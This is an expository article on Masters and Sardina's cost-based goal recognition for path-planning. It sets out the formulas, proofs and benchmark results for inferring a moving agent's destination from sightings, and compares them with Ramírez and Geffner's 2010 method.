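# Cost-based goal recognition for path-planning (Masters and Sardina, 2017 and 2019)

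## The problem of inferring a destination, and the method the work began from

Goal recognition means working out which of several candidate goals an agent is pursuing by watching what it does. When the agent is moving through a known space, the goal is a destination and the evidence is the few places where an observer has seen it. A cost-based recogniser compares the routes the agent might be taking and favours the destinations for which its movements so far look efficient. Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina, then at RMIT University in Melbourne, adapted this idea to path-planning, the part of automated planning that finds routes over a map, and found that it needs much less computation there. Sardina has also worked on how an agent can behave so as to mislead such an observer, which Sardina calls the "dual problem" in *Goal-Intention Recognition*.

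*Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) opens with an example set in an airport. A surveillance system has a plan of the terminal showing its entrances and boarding gates. A person of interest walks in, buys a paper, uses the bathroom and gets a coffee, and cameras record some of this. The system must judge, early enough for staff to intercept them, whether the person is heading for a particular gate. A computer-controlled character in a strategy game faces much the same problem when it tries to predict where a human player is taking an army.

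### The problem stated exactly

The map is a graph whose nodes are locations. An edge joins two locations if the agent can move directly between them, and each edge has a cost of zero or more, usually its length. A path is a sequence of joined nodes, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its edges. The optimal cost c(s,g) is the lowest cost of any path from s to g.

A recognition problem adds four things to the map: a start location s, a set of candidate goals, a sequence O of locations where the observer has seen the agent, and a prior probability for each goal, which is how likely it was before any observations. The observed locations need not be adjacent, since the observer may have missed the agent between them. A path fits the observations if it passes through all the observed locations in order. The solution is a probability for each candidate goal.

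Masters and Sardina made the start part of the problem, so a traveller who comes in by a different door poses a different problem. They chose this because the observer is likely to know an entrance, such as a gate, in advance. Some other researchers treat the start as simply the first observation.

They also keep the setting simple. The map does not change, moves always succeed, and there is no speed, heading or fuel to track. The agent's current state is therefore just its location, which an observer can learn from one sighting. This is rarely true of general planning problems, and much of what follows depends on it.

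### From stored plans to a planner

Goal recognition traditionally relied on a plan library. Developers wrote down in advance the plans an agent might follow, each leading to some goal, and the recogniser inferred the agent's goal from the plan that best matched the observed actions. Kautz's *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition* gave the first formal description of this process, using a hierarchical library of event types and an inference rule that roughly preferred the fewest plans that together accounted for all the observations. This early approach could not express uncertainty, and probabilistic versions soon followed.

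Somebody still had to write the library, and any list of routes will be incomplete because the number of ways to get from one point to another in a city or at sea is potentially infinite. Libraries also work poorly for an agent with two simultaneous aims, because it is often unclear when a plan for each can be combined into a good plan for both.

In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with a planner. A classical planner is a general-purpose program that takes a description of a domain (the facts that hold at the start, and what each action requires, changes and costs) and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. The observer can use it to generate plans as needed. This approach loses little, because a library can be translated into a planning problem. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner,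 2016), written in 2009, extended that translation to libraries containing cycles.

Their 2009 test compares the costs of two plans for each goal, the lowest-cost plan overall and the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions in order. It keeps the goal only if the two costs are equal. In one of their examples, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", and the lowest-cost plan for each word costs 14. Including the observed moves raises the cost above 14 for "year" and "yeast" but not for "tray", so the test keeps only "tray".

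This works only if the agent acts optimally. One unnecessary step can eliminate the true goal, and enough of them will eliminate every candidate. The method also doesn't rank the goals that remain. In another of the 2009 examples, an agent starts in room A of a building and might be heading for room C, I or K. Two observed moves rule out room C but don't show whether room I is likelier than room K. Ramírez and Geffner saw this as a critical limitation and, in the same paper, suggested weighting each goal by the difference between the two costs instead of requiring that difference to be zero. The probabilistic version they built a year later compared a different pair of costs.

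### The 2010 formula

The example that opens Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, published in 2010, is an agent on an 11-by-11 grid. Straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2. The agent sets out from the middle of the bottom row, there are six candidate goals labelled A to F, and it reaches E by a route that is not the shortest way to any of them. The 2009 test would discard all six. The 2010 method keeps them all and gives each a probability, starting from Bayes' rule:

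P(g | O) = α · P(O | g) · P(g)

Here P(g) is the prior probability of goal g, P(O | g) is the likelihood of the observed behaviour if g is the goal, and α is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The difficulty lies in the likelihood, which Ramírez and Geffner derive from two costs. In path-planning terms, these are:

- c(s,O,g), the cost of the cheapest path from s to g that fits the observations;
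- c¬(s,O,g), the cost of the cheapest path from s to g that does not fit them, because it misses at least one or visits them in the wrong order.

The cost difference is the first minus the second:

X = c(s,O,g) − c¬(s,O,g)

To get from X to a likelihood, Ramírez and Geffner suppose that an agent pursuing g is exponentially less likely to behave in a given way the more that way costs. So P(O | g) is proportional to e^(−β·c(s,O,g)), and the probability of not producing the observations is proportional, with the same constant, to e^(−β·c¬(s,O,g)). Dividing one by the other gives e^(−βX). Since the agent must either fit the observations or not, the two probabilities add up to 1, and a line of algebra yields:

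P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + e^(βX))

If all the priors are equal, a goal's probability is proportional to this quantity, so a goal with a lower cost difference is more probable. Before normalising, the value is close to 1 for a large negative cost difference, one half for a difference of zero, and close to 0 for a large positive difference.

After six steps on the grid, the cheapest path to A that fits the agent's movements costs 7 + 3√2, about 11.24, while the cheapest path that does not fit them costs 1 + 5√2, about 8.07. X is therefore about 3.17 for A. For C it is 2(√2 − 1), about 0.83. With β set to 1, the rule gives A about 0.04 and C about 0.30 before normalising, so C is between seven and eight times as probable as A.

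X is negative when avoiding the observations would force the agent to take a detour. E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith, in *A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates*, give an example with one observed move and two goals. The first goal costs 3 to reach with or without that move, so X is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. The second costs 2 with the move and 4 without it, so X is −2 and the likelihood is 0.88. After normalising with equal priors, the second goal has a probability of about 0.64. E-Martín and colleagues understandably find this "somewhat counterintuitive", since the observed move lies on a cheapest path to each goal.

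Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that the formula contains an approximation. The likelihood of the observations should be the sum of the probabilities of all the plans that fit them, but the formula compares only the lowest-cost plan that fits with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If a goal has four plans of equally low cost and only one fits the observations, counting plans makes the agent three times as likely to follow one that doesn't fit, whereas the formula makes the two outcomes equally likely. The approximation is reasonable when low-cost plans are much more probable than high-cost ones and the best plan of each kind is either unique or different in cost from the best plan of the other kind. The second condition often fails in navigation, because city blocks and open floors tend to offer many equally short routes.

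### β and the rational agent

The constant β sets how sharply the observer penalises departures from the lowest-cost path. Masters and Sardina explain in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* that when β is above 1, even slight departures count heavily against a goal, while a value between 0 and 1 suits an observer who is more sceptical that the agent is behaving rationally. As β approaches zero, costs lose their influence and, with equal priors, all goals approach equal probability.

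Changing β has a large effect on the probabilities. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 in the grid example changes the likelihoods for A and C to about 0.42 and 0.48, and C's advantage shrinks from more than sevenfold to about 14 per cent. On the much larger maps that Masters and Sardina used, β = 1 tended to produce probabilities of 1 or 0, while β = 0.01 tended to level them out, for example to 0.33 each for three goals. They settled on 0.1. With equal priors, β does not affect the order of the goals, so the ranking is more robust than the probabilities. If an operator sets an alarm to sound when the probability of one gate passes 80 per cent, whether it sounds depends heavily on the choice of β.

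Whatever the value of β, the method assumes that the agent prefers lower-cost paths and measures cost in the same way as the observer. Without some such assumption, seeing the agent near gate 12 would give no evidence about whether it was heading there. But people do not always want the shortest route. Masters and Sardina describe a traveller who leaves Melbourne for either Sydney, to the north-east, or Adelaide, to the west, and is later seen at Lakes Entrance, on the coast east of Melbourne. A cost-based recogniser correctly picks Sydney. It predicts that the next stop will be an inland town such as Bombala, because that is on the lowest-cost route to Sydney from Lakes Entrance, though a person who has come this far along the coast is probably enjoying it and will carry on to Eden. This mistake about the traveller's preferences may not matter to someone waiting in Sydney, but it would matter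 to someone hoping to meet the traveller on the way.

### Why the formula is expensive

Each candidate goal requires two planning tasks, one for each cost, so ten gates require twenty tasks. Both tasks depend on the whole sequence of observations, so the observer has to redo them after every new sighting. Fifteen sightings of one traveller therefore require three hundred tasks. The 2009 test needed less computation because the lowest cost of reaching a goal does not depend on the observations. The observer can compute it once and reuse it to cut short the search for a plan that fits the observations. E-Martín and colleagues, who wanted recognition fast enough for a robot working around people, reported that the 2010 method could take 15 to 30 minutes even on relatively simple problems.

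The second task is awkward because it requires negative reasoning. The observer must find the cheapest path that does not contain all the observations in order. Such a path may go through none of them, some of them, or all of them in the wrong order. Ramírez and Geffner found a way to do this with an unmodified classical planner. They attach a marker to each observed action, and the action switches its marker on only if the previous observation's marker is already on. The last marker is therefore on exactly when the plan has contained the entire sequence in order. The observer runs the planner twice, once for the goal with the last marker on and once for the goal with it off.

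Route-finding programs have no equivalent. The standard algorithms, Dijkstra's and A*, take a map and two points and return the lowest-cost path between them. One can easily make the path visit a location by planning it in stages, or forbid a location by marking it as a wall. Neither technique can require a path to miss at least one of five locations while leaving it free to use any of the other four. One can call the path-planner many times or rewrite its search, but Masters and Sardina judged both options cumbersome and slow. The requirement is stranger still in continuous space, where a path can nearly always avoid an observed point by swerving an immeasurably small distance around it.

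### How the work appeared

Masters and Sardina proposed two replacements for the 2010 cost difference, one that avoids negative reasoning and one that needs only the start and the agent's current location. They presented them in São Paulo in May 2017 at AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, where the paper won the prize for best student paper. A five-page abridgement, *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain* (2018), followed at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, in a track for prize-winning work from other conferences. The 2017 paper had called the second method "observation-free", but the method has to observe the agent once, so the abridgement renamed it "single-observation".

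The full account appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in February 2019. It extends the definitions and proofs from graphs to continuous space, where the agent is given a physical size so that it can still be said to "miss" an observed point. It also develops the radius of maximum probability, which Masters and Sardina had introduced for graphs in a separate 2017 paper. This is the cost-distance from a goal within which that goal is certain to rank as the most probable. Finally, it examines how far the results hold outside navigation. The formula without negative reasoning applies unchanged to general planning. The single-observation formula applies only if the last observation reveals everything about the agent's situation that affects the cost of reaching the goals. For example, a car's position is not enough if the car has the petrol to reach one destination but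 not the other.

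## What the proofs show about the agent's current location

### Removing the negative reasoning

The simple formula keeps the first cost in the 2010 formula and replaces the second with the cost of the cheapest path of all:

simple cost difference = c(s,O,g) − c(s,g)

The cost difference for a goal g is the extra cost of reaching g by way of the places where the observer has seen the agent. It equals the cost of the lowest-cost route from the start s to g that passes through those places in order, minus c(s,g), the cost of the lowest-cost route from s to g without that requirement. An ordinary path-planner can compute both terms. As in the 2009 test, the observer computes the second only once per goal. An airport could store c(s,g) for every pair of entrance and gate and look the figures up.

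The simple formula predates Masters and Sardina. Ramírez and Geffner made the same comparison in 2009, when they kept a goal only if the difference was zero. A year later they compared the two cost differences and chose the one with negative reasoning. E-Martín and colleagues returned to the simple one in 2015 as an approximation, using quick estimates of the costs instead of full plans. They also stated that the substitution is exact unless the observed actions are part of every optimal plan for the goal. Masters and Sardina proved this and worked out what happens in the exceptional case. The simple formula has since become a standard definition in some work on general planning. For example, Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, use it to define the set of goals that a cost-difference recogniser should return.

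The proof depends on whether the cheapest paths from s to g fit the observations. If the agent has already strayed, so that every path through the observations costs more than c(s,g), then no cheapest path fits them. The cheapest path that does not fit therefore costs c(s,g), and both formulas subtract the same number (Theorem 1). If one cheapest path fits the observations but another misses at least one of them, the cheapest path that does not fit still costs c(s,g), so the formulas agree again (Theorem 2). In the remaining case, which Masters and Sardina call exclusive optimality, every cheapest path to g passes through all the observations. Any path that misses one then costs more than c(s,g), so the 2010 difference is negative while the simple difference is zero (Theorem 3).

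This follows more directly from the fact that every path either fits the observations or does not, so c(s,g) is always the smaller of the two costs in the 2010 formula. The simple difference therefore equals the 2010 difference when the 2010 difference is zero or more, and is zero when the 2010 difference is negative.

Someone who has stopped for coffee is probably no longer on any shortest path to the gates, so Theorem 1 applies to most real walks. Theorem 2 applies to many of the others, at least on open ground, where there are often many equally short paths. For example, on a grid without diagonal moves, there are 3,003 shortest paths to a square ten rows up and five columns across.

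Masters and Sardina suspect that the exception is rarer in general planning, because the order of two actions often does not affect the cost. For example, someone cooking pasta can fill the saucepan before or after opening the packet. If the observer sees them fill the saucepan first, the plan that starts with opening the packet costs the same but does not fit the observations, so Theorem 2 applies. In continuous space, the two formulas can differ only because the agent has a physical size.

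### When the two formulas disagree

*Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain* illustrates exclusive optimality with a house that has a front and a back door. The observer sees someone at the front gate, which is on the only shortest route to the house. Avoiding the gate means a detour to the back door, so the 2010 difference for the house is negative. This does not affect the ranking if the gate is out of the way for every other candidate goal. The differences for those goals are then positive and the same under both formulas, so their order does not change, and the house ranks first whether its own difference is zero or negative (Theorem 4).

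The simple formula and the 2010 formula can rank the goals differently only if the sightings lie on cheapest paths to at least two goals and every cheapest path to at least one of those goals includes them. Ramírez and Geffner used such a case to reject the simple formula. An agent on a grid without diagonal moves sets off north. Goal M is directly north of the start, while L and R are to the north-west and north-east. In Masters and Sardina's version, M is 10 moves away and the other two are 15. A cheapest path to any of the three can start by going north, so the simple formula gives each a difference of zero. Reaching M without passing through the observed squares takes 12 moves, so the 2010 formula gives M a difference of −2 and ranks it first. Ramírez and Geffner argue that M "predicts the observation better" because an efficient agent heading for M has to go north at once, whereas one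 heading for L or R could start by going sideways.

Masters and Sardina reply with a modified map. An obstacle leaves only two shortest routes to L, one of which goes north past the sighting, while R still has 3,003. If having a single shortest route counts in favour of M, having only two should count somewhat in favour of L. But the 2010 formula gives both L and R a difference of zero, because it does so whenever one shortest route passes the sighting and another avoids it. This is a fair objection to the formula's reasoning but a weaker defence of the tie. Counting the shortest routes would still put M first, because M's only shortest route passes the sighting and just one of L's two does.

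Their Circle Line example is harder to settle. A passenger boards the London Underground at Edgware Road and might be going to King's Cross, Moorgate or Liverpool Street, which come in that order along the line. The observer sees the passenger at Great Portland Street, which comes before all three. The simple formula ranks the three stations equally because the passenger is on the lowest-cost route to each. The 2010 formula ranks King's Cross first, then Moorgate, then Liverpool Street. The passenger can avoid Great Portland Street only by going round the loop in the other direction. If the whole loop costs T and the direct ride to a station costs d, the ride the other way costs T − d, so the 2010 difference is d − (T − d), or 2d − T. This is lowest for the nearest station, which therefore gets the highest probability.

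This ranking makes sense if passengers sometimes take the longer way round. Doing so adds less to the journey for someone going to Liverpool Street than for someone going to King's Cross, so Liverpool Street passengers are more likely to do it, and a sighting at Great Portland Street is slightly stronger evidence for King's Cross. The tie makes sense because the efficient routes to all three stations are the same up to this point, and the passenger has followed them exactly. Masters and Sardina leave the choice to the application.

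The choice of formula usually makes only a small difference. When the 2010 difference is negative, the 2010 formula gives a likelihood between one half and 1, and the simple formula gives exactly one half. Switching formulas therefore changes the odds between any two goals by less than a factor of two. If twice as many passengers travel to Liverpool Street as to King's Cross, that outweighs the 2010 formula's preference for King's Cross. The Bayesian case for the ranking is sound, but an observer who cares about such small differences should probably collect passenger numbers first.

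In 2019 Masters and Sardina wrote that exclusive optimality happens "routinely" on road and rail networks. In 2017 they had called the case with several goals "extremely unlikely", reasoning that exclusive optimality is unusual for one goal and must be more so for several. The later view is better, because the earlier reasoning assumes that the goals are unrelated, and stations on one line share most of their route. If Great Portland Street is on the only optimal route to King's Cross, it is likely to be on the only optimal route to the next few stations as well. An observer's choice of formula should therefore depend on the map.

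If no path to the goal avoids the sightings, the 2010 difference is minus infinity. The likelihood approaches 1 as the difference falls, so a program can treat this as a special case. The 2017 paper argued that the probabilities cannot be calculated in this case, but the later versions accept that the problem is easy to fix.

### Why the route so far cancels out

The simple formula still uses the whole list of sightings. The single-observation formula needs only the last of them, the agent's current location n:

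single-observation cost difference = c(n,g) − c(s,g)

To see why this is enough, divide the cheapest path that fits the observations at n. The first part runs from the start through all the sightings to n, and the second runs from n to the goal. Call the cost of the first part k. Then:

c(s,O,g) = k + c(n,g)

Subtracting c(s,g) from both sides shows that the simple difference is k plus the single-observation difference. The value of k does not depend on the goal, because the agent has already travelled the observed path whichever goal it is pursuing. Adding k therefore raises every candidate's difference by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, which is Theorem 5.

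Here is a numerical example of the cancellation. On one of the maps in the papers, the optimal cost from the start is 8 to goal R and 11 to goal L, and the optimal cost between R and L is 9. Suppose there are several equally short routes, so that exclusive optimality does not arise, and the agent is now at a cost of 2 from R and 7 from L. It may have walked straight there at a cost of 6, or wandered there at a cost of 16 while the observer watched the whole path.

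| Cost difference | R | L | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-observation formula | 2 − 8 = −6 | 7 − 11 = −4 | 2 |
| Simple formula, after a direct walk of 6 | 6 + 2 − 8 = 0 | 6 + 7 − 11 = 2 | 2 |
| Simple formula, after a walk of 16 | 16 + 2 − 8 = 10 | 16 + 7 − 11 = 12 | 2 |

R ranks first each time. The extra 10 units of wandering make the agent look less efficient, but they count equally against both goals.

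With its sign reversed, the single-observation difference is the progress the agent has made towards a goal since it started. Here the agent is 6 units closer to R and 4 units closer to L, so R is more probable. The ranking therefore depends on where the agent started, and the nearest goal need not rank first. On another of Masters and Sardina's grids, an agent 4 units from one goal is more probably heading for the other. An agent elsewhere on that grid is about 10 units from the first goal and probably heading for it.

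### What the theorem preserves

Masters and Sardina describe the probability distribution as "observation-independent" in the 2017 abstract and as independent of the agent's past behaviour in the 2019 abstract. Theorem 5 proves only that the ranking of the goals and the gaps between their cost differences stay the same. The probabilities usually change, as Masters and Sardina say in the body of the 2017 paper. This is because the curve that converts cost differences into likelihoods flattens out far below zero. A gap of 2 between two large negative cost differences therefore makes the goals look almost equally likely, while the same gap between higher cost differences separates them clearly.

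The two formulas are guaranteed to rank the goals the same way only if the priors are equal, which the 2017 paper assumes. Suppose β is 1 and L was twice as likely as R before anyone saw the agent. After the direct walk, the simple formula makes the evidence about four times as likely under R as under L, which is enough to put R first. The single-observation formula makes it less than 2 per cent more likely under R, so L stays first. An observer with strong expectations about where people go should therefore use the simple formula, or at least not rely on the theorem to justify the single-observation formula.

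The cancellation also depends on comparing costs by subtraction. Vered and Kaminka's method for recognising goals while the agent is still moving divides the optimal cost by the cost of the cheapest path that fits the observations, and treats a higher ratio as more probable. After the direct walk in the example, R scores 8/8, or 1, and L scores 11/13, or about 0.85. After the wandering walk, R scores 8/18, or about 0.44, and L scores 11/23, or about 0.48, so L now ranks above R although the agent is in the same place. Masters and Sardina acknowledge that this ratio is known to match human judgements about goals well. Theorem 5 applies only when costs are subtracted, so whether the route should count depends on which model of the agent the observer chooses.

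### Calculating the answer before the agent arrives

Since the ranking depends only on the start and the current location, an observer can calculate it for every location before anyone enters the building. Masters and Sardina call the result a heat map. For a given entrance, it records the probability that the single-observation formula would assign to each goal if the agent appeared at each location. A guard who notices someone behaving oddly can look up the most likely gate if they know which door the person used, even if they don't know the route the person took. An operator concerned about one gate can watch only the places where that gate ranks first and start tracking people when they arrive there.

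Masters and Sardina say that computing a heat map takes one call to the path-planner for each goal at each location. Dijkstra's algorithm needs far less computation, because one run from a goal finds the path cost between that goal and every other location. If some edges are one-way, the run has to follow them backwards. These results include the costs from all the entrances, so they don't need to be recalculated for each one. Continuous space has infinitely many locations, so the observer must either divide it into a grid or do the calculation only at points of interest. An observer interested in only one goal may be able to use that goal's radius of maximum probability instead of a heat map.

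The heat map is more reliable for identifying the top-ranked goal than for giving each goal's probability. For example, an alarm set to sound at 80 per cent probability could behave differently with a heat map than with a system that had followed the same person from the door.

Avoiding planner calls while the agent is moving matters even more in robotics, where a route has to respect how the robot can accelerate and turn. According to *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023), computing the probability for one observation and one candidate goal can take many minutes under these constraints. The paper's method draws on the work of both Ramírez and Masters to avoid using a planner at run time.

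### Where the cancellation fails

The proof needs k to be the same for every goal. This holds in plain navigation because the observer knows where the agent started, a sighting reveals everything that matters about the agent's state, and the agent must have visited the observed locations in the order they were observed. The last two conditions often fail in general planning, where actions may be reversible or simultaneous and seeing one action seldom reveals the whole situation. Even on a map, seeing someone turn left does not show where they are.

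Masters and Sardina show that limited fuel is enough to break the result. In their example, a vehicle sets off with 10 litres of petrol, and the observer sees it several times, most recently at a point on the way to two possible destinations. One destination takes 8 litres to reach and the other takes 12. A driver going to the first can pass directly through all the observed points, but a driver going to the second has to visit a petrol station first, so the lowest-cost route through those points is longer. The cost of getting to the current location therefore depends on the destination and no longer cancels out. A fuel reading at the last sighting would fix this, because the observer could then work out the cost of arriving there with that much petrol, which is the same for both destinations.

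Sometimes the decisive evidence is in an earlier observation. In another of their examples, someone loads a gun and then arrives at an airport, which fits both candidate goals, shooting an ambassador and going on holiday. The simple formula takes account of the gun, because loading it is wasted effort for a holidaymaker. The single-observation formula takes account of it only if the last observation shows what the person is carrying. Similarly, if someone drops and breaks the only glass in a kitchen and then takes milk from the fridge, an observer who sees only the milk will still consider a glass of milk possible.

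Working out which facts the last observation must reveal for a given set of goals is difficult, and Masters and Sardina leave it to future work.

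## What the computer tests show about speed, agreement and wandering agents

### The test problems

A planning task can take a millisecond or a minute, so counting tasks does not show how much time an observer saves. Masters and Sardina therefore timed all three formulas on maps from Moving-AI, a public collection of test problems for path-planners. Some maps are landscapes from the strategy game StarCraft. The others are layouts of connected rooms, chosen because they resemble airport terminals and shopping centres. Each map is a grid of 512 by 512 squares.

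Each original problem has a start and one destination. Masters and Sardina turned these into recognition problems by adding two to five reachable goals at random locations. They then used a variant of A* to generate an optimal, suboptimal or greedy path to the real goal. The recogniser received 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the locations on that path, either as an unbroken stretch from the start or as a random selection from the whole path.

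These choices give 18 versions of each original problem. The 2017 tests used 990 recognition problems, and the 2019 tests used a new set of 774, with 540 in rooms and 234 in landscapes. Each average in the 2019 results therefore covers only 30 room problems or 13 landscape problems.

### Where the time went

These are the average times per problem in 2019 when the agent followed an optimal path and the observer had seen the first half of it:

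| Map | 2010 formula | Simple formula | Single-observation formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | over 180 seconds | 3.1 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Landscapes | 51.4 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

The simple formula was at least 58 times as fast as the 2010 formula in the rooms and 33 times as fast in the landscapes. The true figure for the rooms is higher, because Masters and Sardina stopped any calculation that ran for three minutes. Across all the combinations they tested in 2019, the smallest advantage was about ninefold.

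Making fewer planner calls accounts for only a small part of the time saved. The simple formula halves the number of planning tasks after each sighting, which would halve the time if all tasks took equally long. The time did halve on some completely open maps that Masters and Sardina made by hand. The rest of the time saved comes from avoiding the negative reasoning, which was far slower than ordinary planning on the benchmark maps.

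To find the lowest-cost path that does not fit the observations, Masters and Sardina modified A* to count how many observations each partial path had passed through and to drop any path that had passed through them all. The same square reached after three observations and after four then counts as two search states, so a longer list of observations makes the search larger. When the observations were consecutive, the search also kept reaching the last one by different routes. Masters and Sardina let some of the abandoned calculations finish and found that the cost difference for the true goal was zero, so the program had spent more than three minutes looking for a second path with the same cost as the first.

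Dropping the rest of the route saves little more time. In the table, the single-observation formula is only about 10 per cent faster than the simple one. It was twice as fast in the tests that used the first 20 per cent of a path because those tests always ran first on a new problem, so the simple formula's time included calculating c(s,g) for later use. The single-observation formula has a much larger advantage when the observer prepares a heat map in advance and then looks up the answer, but the tests did not time this.

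### What the comparison leaves out

Masters and Sardina wrote their own code for the slow baseline, the 2010 formula, and its speed varied between their two papers. In 2017 they described it as four to 12 times slower than the simple formula in the rooms. For suboptimal paths with the first 20 per cent observed, it averaged 31 seconds in 2017 and 95 seconds in 2019, although the later computer had a faster processor. The simple formula averaged 6.8 seconds in 2017 and 7.2 in 2019. The problem sets differed, but a threefold change in one method and almost none in the other suggests that the exact ratio between their speeds means little.

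Theorem 1 also offers a quicker way to calculate the 2010 formula. When the agent has strayed from every lowest-cost path to a goal, the two formulas give the same difference for that goal. A baseline that used this shortcut would therefore need the slow negative search only for goals whose simple difference is zero. Masters and Sardina tried a much faster suboptimal search, which gave roughly the same probabilities, but they rejected it because it lost the exceptional cases they wanted to study.

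Masters and Sardina did not time other fast recognisers. Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Online Recognition of Navigation Goals Through Goal Mirroring*, also avoid the negative search. They join the observed route to a newly planned path from the agent's current location to each goal, then compare the result with the ideal path from the start. For ten gates and fifteen sightings, this takes 160 planner calls, while the 2010 formula takes 300. The single-observation formula also takes 160 if the observer uses a point-to-point planner as the sightings arrive, with ten calls for the costs from the start and 150 for the costs from the current locations.

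Vered and Kaminka reduced the number of planner calls further with two shortcuts. Their program keeps its previous ranking if a new sighting agrees with a path it has already planned, and it discards a goal once the agent moves away from it. On 220 problems in a simulated three-dimensional space, the two shortcuts together could cut both planner calls and running time by more than 80 per cent. So the Moving-AI tests show a large speed advantage over one implementation of the 2010 formula, but they don't show that either new formula is the fastest recogniser available.

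A second limit, which matters more to someone guarding a gate, is that the results do not show how often each formula ranked the true goal first. They show how often each formula gave the true goal the same probability as the 2010 formula, and the average difference when it did not. The simple formula always matched the 2010 formula, and the single-observation formula always put the same goal first or equal first. This agreement is a useful check on the programs, since the theorems already guarantee it outside the exceptional case, but it does not show that the formulas were accurate, because two recognisers that agree can both be wrong.

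The exceptional case, exclusive optimality, never arose in the randomly generated problems. Masters and Sardina reproduced it only by rebuilding Ramírez and Geffner's grid with three goals to the north and no diagonal moves. On that grid, the 2010 formula gave the middle goal a probability of 0.342 and the others 0.329 each, while the new formulas gave all three 0.333. Large grids have many equally short paths, so the absence of such cases there is little evidence of how often they occur on a railway.

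### Why the single-observation probabilities flatten

The single-observation formula preserved the ranking but rarely the probabilities. Masters and Sardina found that it matched the 2010 probability for the true goal in at most 17 per cent of problems for any combination of map, path and observations. Where the two probabilities differed, the average difference ranged from 0.14 to 0.49, which is enough to stop an alarm from sounding.

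The example with goals R and L shows the size of the effect. With β set to 1, the rule 1 / (1 + e^(βX)) turns the single-observation differences of −6 and −4 into likelihoods of 0.998 and 0.982. After normalising, R gets 0.504 and L gets 0.496, so the two goals look almost equally likely. The simple formula gives R 0.807 if the agent walked straight to its current location. On maps where a path costs several hundred units, the differences can lie much further along the flat part of the curve.

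In 2019 Masters and Sardina also tested a version that added 800 to every single-observation difference. This moved all the values far above zero, where the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the likelihood is practically e^(−βX). The ratio between two goals' likelihoods then depends only on the gap between their cost differences. For R and L, adding any large constant gives probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119. Adding 800 raised the share of exact matches to between 8 and 83 per cent, depending on the combination, and reduced the average difference to about 0.05 or less.

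The remaining mismatches are expected because 0.881 still differs from 0.807. Adding 800 gives the same answer as the simple formula would after a very wasteful walk. To reproduce the simple formula exactly, the constant must be the cost of the observed route so far, which is 6 for the direct walk to R and L. An observer who knows that cost has already done the work that the single-observation formula was meant to avoid.

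### Confidence that rises as the agent wanders

A more surprising fault of the same curve is that wandering can make the observer more certain of the agent's destination. If the agent wanders for another 10 units before reaching the same place, the simple differences for R and L rise from 0 and 2 to 10 and 12. The probability of R rises from 0.807 to 0.881, even though the extra 10 units bring the agent no closer to either goal.

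Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, proved that this is a general property of the 2010 formula. They first had to define irrational behaviour for an observer who does not know the real goal. Peeling potatoes is wasted effort if the goal is fried eggs but not if it is boiled potatoes. Heating the oven is wasted effort for every goal if the only candidates are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup. The paper calls one sequence of observations "uniformly less rational" than another if it raises the cost of reaching every candidate goal by the same amount. When this happens, the formula gives a higher probability to the goal it already rates most likely.

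In one example, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid with three goals follows an optimal path towards the first goal until it reaches a square, then repeatedly loops back to that square. With β at 1, the 2010 formula gives the first goal a probability of 0.9693 on the first visit to the square and 0.9842 on the second. With β at 0.1, the probability rises from 0.42 on the first visit to 0.48 on the tenth. If the agent instead loops back to its starting point, the probability of each goal stays at one third.

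The error is limited because uniform wandering can never quite double the odds of one goal against another, as long as the cost differences start at zero or above. In the looping example, the odds of the first goal against the second rise from about 32 to 1 to about 63 to 1, which is close to the maximum. An observer might care more that the formula doesn't become less certain. When the agent zigzags between the goals, the 2010 formula with β at 1 gives the third goal a probability of 0.98 and, a few steps later, gives the first goal more than 0.99, so the observer can't tell from either probability that the agent is behaving strangely.

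Masters and Sardina correct the rise in confidence by replacing the curve with a plain exponential, which makes the likelihood proportional to e^(−βX). Adding the same amount to every cost difference X then multiplies every likelihood by the same factor, and normalising cancels that factor. The probability of the looping agent's first goal therefore stays at 0.9842 however many loops the agent makes. The change also removes the flattening, because the single-observation and simple formulas now give identical probabilities without any added constant. Masters and Sardina had earlier blamed the flattening on a loss of numerical precision, but in this paper they attribute it to the shape of the curve.

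Switching to a plain exponential improves the single-observation formula more than Masters and Sardina suggest. Unequal priors could change the order of the goals under the original curve. The exponential makes the cost of the route so far cancel out whatever the priors are, so a heat map can give the same probabilities as an observer who has followed the agent from the start.

### A formula that loses confidence

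An observer watching someone walk in circles should arguably become less certain, and a plain exponential only keeps the certainty constant. Masters and Sardina therefore make β depend on how efficient the agent has been. Their rationality measure is the largest value, over all the goals, of the ratio that Vered and Kaminka use to rank them:

RM = the maximum over all goals of c(s,g) / c(s,O,g)

The measure is 1 if the agent is on an optimal path to at least one goal, and it falls when the agent's route is wasteful for all of them. The self-modulating formula then sets β equal to RM^γ, where γ is a positive constant that controls how quickly confidence drops:

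P(g | O) = α · e^(−βX), with β = RM^γ

After the direct walk to R and L, the measure is 1 and R's probability is 0.881. After the wandering walk, the measure is about 0.48, so with γ set to 2, β falls to about 0.23 and R's probability drops to 0.61. R still ranks first, as it does under the 2010 formula. For the looping agent, the probability of the first goal falls from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.58 on the second, 0.43 on the third and 0.34 on the tenth.

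Masters and Sardina also state a theorem that any two distinguishable goals move closer together in probability as the agent becomes less rational, but their own looping results contradict it. Between the first and second visits, the gap between the second and third goals widens from about 0.016 to 0.156, because both gain probability that the first goal loses. When the extra cost is the same for every goal, the ratio between any two probabilities moves towards 1, even if the difference between them grows.

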